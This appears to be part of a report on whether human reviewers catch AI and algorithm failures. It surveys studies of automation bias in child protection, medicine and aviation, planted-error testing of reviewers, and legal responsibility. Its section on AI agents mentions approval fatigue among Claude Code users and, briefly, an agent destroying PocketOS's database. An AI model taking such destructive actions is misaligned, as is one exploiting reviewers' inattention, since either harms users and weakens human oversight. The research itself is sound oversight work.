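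The second evaluation compared the period before the tool was introduced with a period after its repair, October 2019 to March 2021. Staff had become less likely to investigate low-risk reports and substantially more likely to investigate high-risk ones, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024). The pandemic and other policy changes make some of the results hard to interpret. For example, the share of investigated children for whom the county opened a case fell by 20%, but it also fell by 18% in abuse cases, where the tool plays no part in the decision to investigate.

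Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, counted the reports that staff turned down but that were followed within six months by a child's removal from home. After the tool was introduced, the rate of these misses fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. The improvement came from the highest-risk cases, where staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. That rule makes staff follow the score more often, which helps if the score is right but does harm otherwise.

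Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county. The team writes that the fault affected only a small fraction of reports. That is hard to reconcile with Cheng and Chouldechova's data, in which the average displayed score was about a point too low for senior, junior and temporary staff. The team's main results do not depend on how many reports were affected, because they used scores recalculated with a later version of the tool.

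The best evidence that such a tool can help children comes from a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in Colorado, reported in *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Teams of about five social workers could consult a similar score for some families but not for others. The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children in the group with the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall and did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes from the teams' meetings suggest that, with the score, they could concentrate on what had changed in a family.

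Grimon and Mills present the trial as evidence for human oversight. They randomised access to the score but kept people in every group, because the law and practical constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide alone. Their conclusion that people with the tool would outperform the tool alone therefore depends on statistical estimates. The trial also did not test how the teams would respond to a fault.

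### Alarms in hospitals

Doctors reject computer advice far more often than Allegheny's screeners did. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined about 157,000 prescription warnings. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 53% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half appropriate, but the share ranged from 12% for warnings about kidney function to 92% for warnings about allergies. A hospital that knew only its override rate could not tell whether prescribers were ignoring good warnings or the software was producing bad ones.

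Alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment, raise the same difficulty. At five American hospitals using an alarm called TREWS, clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) found that when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patients' rate of death in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment for differences between patients. The hospitals did not assign quick responses at random, so part of that difference may reflect other factors, such as how busy the ward was.

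In April 2020 the committee responsible for clinical AI at the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alarm made by Epic, a supplier of medical records software. The alarm depended partly on signs such as fever. COVID-19 also causes fever, so patients with the new disease, who were unfamiliar inputs to the model, set it off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes the case.

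Other hospitals saw the same surge. Wong and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic alarm at 24 hospitals in the three weeks before and after their first COVID-19 cases. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so there were 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. Doctors could see that something had changed without identifying a particular false alarm. The committee also had the authority to act and a safe fallback, since staff could keep looking for sepsis as they had before.

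The alarm's missed cases were harder to see. In a separate study of the same Michigan hospital, Wong and colleagues looked at patients from December 2018 to October 2019, before the pandemic. The model had missed 67% of those with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. When the model misses a patient, clinicians have no alert to reject, so even a perfect record of overrides would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by comparing the alerts with the patients' eventual diagnoses.

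Some recent evidence also suggests that using AI weakens the kind of independent judgment that the Allegheny staff had. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of procedures before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, and the patients may have changed. But if the effect is real, these doctors would be less likely than before to notice a growth that the AI missed.

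### Approving what an AI agent does

Programmers who use AI agents can face dozens of approval requests in an afternoon. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission requests. The company cited approval fatigue as a reason to automate some of the checks, since people tend to stop reading requests after granting many of them.

An approval rate of 93% can result from very good or very bad review. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. A careful programmer rejects those 10, along with 60 that are harmless but unhelpful. A tired one rejects 70 at random and, on average, stops fewer than one dangerous request. Both approve 93%, so to tell them apart, someone would have to examine the requests themselves or plant a few bad ones.

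People appear to change how they supervise Claude Code as they gain experience, according to other figures Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

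That is plausible, and it may be a sensible use of attention for a programmer whose files are backed up, but it would have been too slow to save PocketOS's database. The figures also don't show how many interruptions prevented harm. A programmer may stop an agent because it is about to delete something or because she has changed her mind about a design.

People may take an AI agent's permission requests more seriously if it asks less often. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining Claude Code to a restricted set of files and network connections had reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use. The agent can do routine work freely within those limits and has to ask the programmer only when it needs to go outside them. The figure does not measure whether people examine the remaining requests more carefully.

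### What reviewers say about their own checking

Surveys can reach many more reviewers than a field study, but they measure what people say they do. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, using samples that matched each country's population by age, sex and region. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Most were ordinary users with no assigned oversight duty, and the 66% may include people who relied on an unchecked answer only once. Still, people have little reason to exaggerate this kind of carelessness, so the true share may be higher.

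In early 2017, Allegheny County's consultants surveyed the screeners, who did have that duty. The published percentages suggest fewer than 20 respondents, so the exact figures mean little. Nearly three quarters said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. They responded by telling a supervisor, checking the data or contacting technical staff. More than 60% rarely or never made an extra search when a score was high, mostly because they had already looked or because the score drew on the same records. This may help explain why scores that were too high so often went uncorrected.

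If the answers are accurate, reviewers were attentive and had somewhere to report a problem. Yet the fault lasted another two years, according to Cheng and Chouldechova's dates. Some of the scores that seemed wrong may have been correct, and others may have been wrong for different reasons, such as the duplicate identity numbers that the county had fixed in November 2016. A supervisor who received a report of a wrong score would have had to compare it with other reports, and then with the original data, to discover that the tool was reading zeros.

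## Experiments on whether people notice wrong outputs

Nobody in Allegheny knew which risk scores were wrong until researchers recalculated them. Experimenters avoid that problem by planting errors themselves or using questions with known answers.

### From the cockpit to the X-ray room

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer that monitored the gauges and prompted them when something needed attention. The students knew that the gauges were always right, but the computer occasionally failed. When it missed an event, students with the computer responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with gauges alone. When it gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

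The students without a computer noticed nearly everything, so the events cannot have been hard to see. The others presumably looked at the gauges less often because they had the computer.

Professionals can make the same mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so 82% and 46% of the time. These gaps overstate the harm of wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of correct ones. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic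 study of 223 health professionals in which accuracy was significantly lower with wrong advice than with no advice.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. A reviewer may still be worth having in that case if the errors they catch are much more serious than the ones they add, a difference that average accuracy does not show.

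### Doctors with flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

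Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where everyone saw sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other cases by about 28 points on average. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the bad advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from doctors being misled and how much from their not getting good advice.

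Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used an AI system's own errors instead of planting any. They asked 46 doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin disease. Each doctor answered alone, then saw the system's answer with its sources and could change their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts can also be used to calculate how well the doctors reviewed the system's answers.

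| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right (644 answers) | 577 | 67 |
| System wrong (92 answers) | 31 | 61 |

The doctors caught 31 of the system's 92 mistakes, or 34%, and wrongly overrode 67 of its 644 correct outputs, or 10%. As a result, the doctors made 128 mistakes with the system, compared with the 92 it would have made alone.

This is weak evidence for removing the doctors. The questions came from public collections that may have been in the model's training data, and there was no patient to examine. If the two rates had stayed the same, the doctors would have improved on a system that was wrong more than 24% of the time. A version of the system was wrong 38% of the time on open-ended questions from case reports too recent to be in its training data. Open-ended questions are harder for doctors too, so their rates might have changed.

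In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, an expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

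Such low figures can be misleading because this mistake isn't possible in most cases. In 17 decisions in Chanda's study, a doctor gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong one from the system. That is 2% of all 736 decisions, but 35% of the 48 in which the doctor was right at first and the system was wrong.

AI can also make people worse at finding mistakes in other people's work. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) studied researchers who were checking whether they could reproduce published social science. AI-assisted teams did no better than human-only teams on any measure and found fewer major errors.

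### The same wrong mark with two labels

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) isolated the effect of believing that a mark came from AI by changing only its stated source. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. In one version four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the other only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that the suggested mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grader, then asked all of them for their own mark.

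When the suggestion was too harsh and was labelled as a colleague's, teachers' marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair mark. The AI label increased that distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no clear difference, with an average distance of 1.9 points for the colleague label and 1.8 for the AI label.

The researchers suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. Teachers generally considered the AI less able than a human grader, but the difference was smaller when its mark was harsh. The researchers asked about this only after the teachers had seen the marks, so this explanation is plausible rather than demonstrated. The effect seemed strongest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, although some of these comparisons are uncertain.

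If the pattern applies to benefits staff, they would be most reluctant to correct wrongful refusals, which hurt claimants most. Allegheny's screeners also corrected few of the scores that were too high. But much of the problem in Greece had nothing to do with AI, since a large part of the three-point error remained even when a colleague had supposedly set the mark and teachers only had to count the correct answers.

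### Judging first and checking the original data

One remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think?* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested 199 online participants on this design and others that interrupted quick acceptance of the AI's advice. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants disliked the most effective ones.

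In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) also varied when people saw the AI's answer, in experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Seeing the AI's answer first made people more deferential. Among doctors who also got a written explanation, the share who were never right when the AI was wrong was 19 percentage points higher if the AI's answer came first. However, each doctor saw only two or three wrong answers, and could easily misdiagnose all of those cases without deferring to the AI. Once everyone had seen the same information, the order made no significant difference to overall accuracy.

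In another trial, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer first, 82% when they saw it after giving their own, and 75% without it. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so deferring to it mostly helped.

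The same trial found that an AI's second opinion can be influenced by the first. When the AI had already seen the doctor's three diagnoses, all three appeared in its own supposedly independent list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it went first. An organisation that wants independent judgments from a person and an AI therefore has to collect both before either sees the other's.

Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the system's answer can form their own opinion, but they may still abandon it. All the doctors in Chanda's study answered before they saw the system's answer, yet when they were right and the system was wrong, they gave up their own answer about a third of the time.

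*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists made better judgments when they received contextual information that the AI did not have. AI predictions did not improve performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence. If a radiologist and an AI both interpret a shadow on the same X-ray as disease, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since both would be wrong if the shadow came from a fold in the patient's gown.

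This fits what happened in Allegheny, where screeners could consult records that the fault had not affected. But access to accurate information is not enough if people don't use it. Skitka's students had accurate gauges, and the Greek teachers had a complete list of correct and incorrect answers. Checking also has to be easy, because people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

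### Explanations and confidence displays

Xu's lay participants had to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. The AI classified ten of each person's twelve images correctly. The researchers compared four ways of presenting its answer and measured how much each changed people's accuracy.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
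| Heat map of the relevant area | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Explanation in words | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Explanations that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. They raised trust without helping people tell good answers from bad ones. Written explanations still gave the best overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right. By these figures, they would do better than a confidence score alone unless the AI was wrong more than about 42% of the time. A company that chose its display by average accuracy would therefore pick the one that made errors hardest to catch.

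Wrong advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' expertise, but the doctors' accuracy had little room to fall, because their task was harder and they put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time without help. Better evidence for the role of expertise is that 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more than the doctors did.

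Other doctors have been easier to mislead. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed 457 hospital clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased AI. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the predictions came without an explanation and by 9.1 points when they came with one, a difference that could easily be chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites both this experiment and one by Umerenkov and colleagues, in which explanations written by a language model made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

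Citations seem more useful because a doctor can check them. In Chanda's study, the system was right 93% of the time when most doctors judged that a source supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. When the system was right, doctors who had been wrong switched to its answer in 77% of cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 34% if they didn't. But when the system was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the system's answer, and in 23 of 25 if they didn't. The doctors rated the sources themselves, so the wrong answers that seemed supported may have been harder to reject even without the sources.

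Vaccaro's team found no significant benefit from displaying explanations or the AI's confidence across the experiments it pooled. A newer display did better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the Pakistani design with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with a numerical rating. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

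The trial tested both additions together, so it does not show which one helped. A higher overall score could also hide some new false overrides, since a red light beside good advice might persuade a doctor to reject it. The test may also have favoured the traffic light, because the researchers wrote the errors and there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. Real language models often make the same mistakes, and three models given the same false zero would probably all show green.

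### Training and accountability

The first Pakistani trial shows that doctors can still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of general training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot with second-year medical students, combined a lecture on AI's limitations with chatbot practice. The students still did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence.

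*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a randomised test of a shorter lesson. Some high-school students read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails, then all the students solved maths puzzles with recommendations that were wrong half the time. Students accepted about half of the wrong recommendations. The lesson did not significantly reduce that share, but it did make students reject more of the right recommendations.

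Letting people experience particular failures looks more promising than warning them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid fail during training, while others only heard that it might. Those who had seen it fail checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. Similar training for the benefits clerk might mean working through real cases in which a blank had turned into a zero.

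Accountability also reduced errors in a second flight simulation, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000). Students who were told they would have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. A clerk who has to justify only how many files she closes has an incentive to check them less carefully.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had about 2,800 people check an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Participants who had to correct any error they reported accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because reporting an error meant extra work. An organisation could act on this last finding by letting reviewers flag a suspicious case with one click and giving the correction to someone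 else.

### Rare failures, long shifts and real stakes

In both Pakistani trials, half of the recommendations could be wrong. In Dratsch's experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in Xu's lay experiment, 17% of the answers were. If a system fails in 2% of cases, a doctor who reads six cases has an 89% chance of seeing no failures. People miss more errors when errors are rare, as Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, so experiments with frequent errors may overstate how many a working reviewer would catch.

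Low stakes probably push the results the other way. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies that did not find automation bias used experts on tasks that matched their jobs. The studies differed in other ways too, but online workers skimming criminal records are a poor guide to how judges would perform.

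Most of these experiments also last only an hour or two, so they provide little evidence about whether people still notice wrong outputs late in a shift or after years in a job. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of language models in medicine use fixed written cases. Such cases leave out the further questions a doctor can ask in a clinic and the interruptions she may face.

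One trial in real clinics is mildly reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that helped prepare patients' consultations with specialists. A statistical comparison could not distinguish the notes of doctors who received the chatbot's reports from those of doctors who did not, which suggests that the doctors did not simply copy its conclusions. But the researchers could not ethically plant dangerous errors in real patients' care, so the trial does not show how the doctors would have handled a wrong report.

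### Planting errors in real work

Airports use threat image projection to test screeners at work without putting anyone in danger. Software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to stop the bag, and a message then reveals that the threat was false. Supervisors can count how many of the images each screener catches. The method also gives screeners regular practice at finding threats they might otherwise never see in their careers.

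A benefits agency could do the same with copies of closed cases. It would change a record so that the program wrongly stops a payment, put the case in the clerk's normal queue and block the letter, so that no family is affected. Suppose it plants 200 such cases over a year and the clerks catch 120. The detection rate is 60%, and the 95% interval is

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.6 ± 0.068

or about 53% to 67%. This assumes that the results are independent. If most of the 200 cases went to two clerks, or contained the same mistake, the real uncertainty would be greater.

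The sample is large enough to estimate the office's catch rate but too small to rank its staff. A clerk who catches 18 of 30 planted errors also has a rate of 60%, but the confidence interval runs from about 42% to 78%. Comparing remedies also takes more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%, the agency would need about 350 planted errors before the change and 350 after it.

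Planted errors can't be used to measure false overrides, in which a clerk reverses a correct decision. The agency could add cases verified as correct, but false overrides are so rare that it would need thousands of these cases. Investigating the overrides that clerks make in live work takes less work. In the earlier example, a clerk corrected 120 wrong stops and reversed 98 correct ones, so phoning those 218 families would identify her false overrides. Together, the planted errors and the investigated overrides supply the rates that the review formula needs.

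The planted errors should resemble real ones and arrive at unpredictable times. Airport screeners can learn to recognise pictures they have seen before, and a clerk would soon spot test cases that all had the same surname. Planting errors also makes wrong cases more common, which may keep clerks more alert. If a queue of 10,000 cases already contains 200 errors, adding another 200 nearly doubles the share that is wrong. The measured rate then applies only as long as the agency continues the tests.

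Most importantly, the agency has to plant the error where the real fault would occur. If it removes the children from the payment file but leaves them in the record on the clerk's screen, a careful clerk can notice the contradiction. In the original failure, the file and the record both came from the same corrupted import. A faithful test would put the false zero in both places, and the clerks would catch almost none of the planted errors, however hard they tried. The agency would then know it needed to give them another source of information or look for the fault in the nightly totals.

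## Law and responsibility for failures

Suppose the benefits agency tests its clerks by planting errors in their cases and finds that the clerks miss almost every false zero. It could reasonably stop paying for case review, but it would still owe something to the couple whose housing payment it stopped. They did nothing wrong and have no other agency to go to. Somebody has to tell them what happened, restore the money and deal with the rent they now owe.

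Supporters of human oversight often claim that it reduces errors, gives the affected person a route to redress, and identifies who is responsible. Each claim can be true without the others. An analyst who watches the nightly totals may prevent hundreds of payments from being wrongly stopped, but an affected family cannot phone her. An appeals clerk may have missed every error in the records she reviewed, yet she can restore a payment in ten minutes once a mother sends her two birth certificates. A manager's printed signature on the decision letter identifies a person but does not prevent or correct mistakes.

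### What the agency owes the family

Redress can work where case review fails because the parents know how many children they have, while the clerk cannot see that the recorded zero is false. But the parents can correct the error only if the agency tells them which fact it relied on. A notice that says "Our records show no children at your address" identifies the fact to correct, whereas "you no longer meet the conditions" does not.

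A program could accept the birth certificates, restart the payment and print an accurate explanation. But it could not answer for the failure, because it has no money to pay in compensation, no job to lose and no authority to promise a change. The agency has the money and authority, but it needs people who can speak and spend on its behalf. Some decisions, such as whether to pursue a struggling family for an overpayment, also need a person's judgment because they are not questions of fact.

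Redress is a poor substitute for prevention. Green (2021) objects in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a right to human review after the event puts the burden on people already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use it. Suppose a fault stops payments to 1,000 families, half of them appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed. The agency then repays 400 families and leaves 600 without their money. If it traces the cause after the first few appeals and searches its records for the same fault, it can repay all 1,000. The duty to correct a failure should therefore include looking for other people affected by it, as HMRC eventually did and Michigan's appeal judges could not.

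### Blaming the nearest operator

When a system fails, people often blame its operator. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. While a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by shifting blame to an operator who had little control over the system.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems but wrote that, without the human failures, the accident would have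 been minor. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automatic systems. One of them raised the nose, and the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them.

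Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes in both accidents, but objects that public accounts tend to look no further than those mistakes. Under American certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover itself goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

Blame does not always fall this way. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. It displayed an error wrongly indicating that it had delivered no radiation, so technicians repeated the dose. Journalists and plaintiffs blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced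 the fault over months of inquiry. The benefits clerk is in much the same position, but people might still blame her if the story broke in the first week.

Elish chose well-known accidents, so they do not show how often this happens. Other research offers some support. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites studies in which people blamed a human for a crash even though automation had limited that person's ability to intervene. People have also assigned responsibility to passengers in fully automated cars, partly because they expected the passengers to foresee the danger. The Post Office convictions, which rested on the presumption that computers work properly, are a worse case than any of Elish's. The case of the Tempe safety driver is less clear, because she could have watched the road.

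Operators who lack control may also feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me*'s drone experiment, 274 people watched ten flights run into trouble and had seven seconds to choose a response. An AI system blocked unsafe actions, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. The last flight crashed whatever they chose. Participants with only one option felt less responsible than the others, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. They seem to have assigned some of the responsibility to nobody, although the researchers did not ask about the organisation that ran the drones.

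People with only one option made the most accurate decisions and prevented the most crashes, but they also felt less responsible. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. A company that wanted someone to blame could exploit this by adding a second button that changes nothing. The researchers argue that such pseudo-choices should not satisfy legal requirements for oversight.

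### Rules that assume people can catch failures

Green thinks many laws already have this flaw. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None requires an agency to test, before using a system, whether people can oversee it. Green argues that people usually cannot, and that the rules therefore make flawed systems look safe while moving the blame from the leaders who bought them to the staff who operate them.

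In Detroit, for example, police arrested an innocent Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". The chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives should have checked the match, but the chief and the companies had put such an unreliable system into use.

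Green also criticises *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 judgment by Wisconsin's Supreme Court that allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences. It then has to be good enough to justify those changes, and a judge's discretion does not make it so.

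Green would replace these rules with "institutional oversight." An agency would first have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision. The algorithm should have a smaller role the more the decision depends on individual judgment and the less trustworthy the algorithm is. If people are to work with it, the agency must have evidence that they can. Developers would test this with lay people in a laboratory, then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring the results after launch. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. Since 2018, for example, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

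Green's argument is a strong case against assuming that a reviewer will catch failures, but a weaker one against human oversight in general. Green defines oversight as human judgment at the moment of a particular decision, which leaves out an analyst who monitors totals across many decisions. Much of what Green calls institutional oversight would count as human oversight under Gaube and colleagues' wider definition. Green also acknowledges that Allegheny's staff overrode many of the tool's errors, so the evidence on individual review is not all bad.

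Green would leave decisions to people when the evidence is uncertain, which puts the burden of proof on the software. But people make mistakes too, and nobody asks an agency to prove that its clerks are accurate before it lets them refuse claims. If the software would wrongly refuse 2% of claims and unaided clerks 5%, delaying the software for a year would mean 300 extra wrong refusals in 10,000 claims. An agency should test the software and the clerks in the same way. If nobody has measured the clerks' accuracy, a small trial with reversible decisions seems better than waiting.

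### From the operator to the organisation

Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing human oversight before working out what would make it effective. They hold that moral responsibility requires power, knowledge and self-control. By this standard, the clerk who saw only a false zero is not responsible, and neither is an overseer whose stop button is broken or whose managers routinely ignore it when it is pressed. The manager who knew that the import program turned blanks into zeros and postponed the repair may meet all three conditions. On their account, several people can be responsible for the same harm.

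An organisation can be answerable even when no individual meets the conditions for responsibility. The programmer may have retired, and the manager may never have heard of the fault. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) distinguishes moral responsibility, which may depend on what a person knew and controlled, from organisational responsibility, which can attach to collective policies and practices. The agency chose the software, set the clerk's quota and decided what her screen would display. It holds the records needed to find the other families, and it can pay them. If the clerk loses her job over the failure instead, the agency has less reason to change anything.

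A large organisation can also hide responsibility, because every department can point to another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. HMRC's child benefit scheme, for example, had no senior official in charge. Naming one would help, provided that person has a budget and the authority to suspend the system. Suppliers can shift blame as well. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous drug. The nurse who failed to catch the error is blamed, while providers disclaim responsibility for downstream harm. The patient should not have to wait for compensation while the hospital and its supplier settle who pays.

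An employee is still responsible for failures within her control. If the mother phones and the clerk refuses to look at the birth certificates, the clerk is to blame for that. An investigator needs records to tell the two situations apart, and *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) recommends logging both the decision and what the operator could see when she approved it. In the original case, the log would show that the clerk's screen displayed a zero, which would clear her.

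Accountability can also discourage careful oversight. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let doubtful outputs stand. The agency could instead ask clerks to explain a random sample of all their decisions, including those where they agreed with the program.

### What current laws require

Most existing rules require a person to be involved in a decision, but a law could instead require evidence that the person's involvement works.

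| Rule | What it requires of people | Evidence that they catch failures |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Meaningful involvement in the decision, or in many cases review on request | None |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Similar, but with fewer limits on automated decisions | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Ability to understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Oversight must be effective, but the Act sets no detection rate or test |
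| California's Physicians Make Decisions Act | A qualified clinician must make any refusal based on medical necessity | None |

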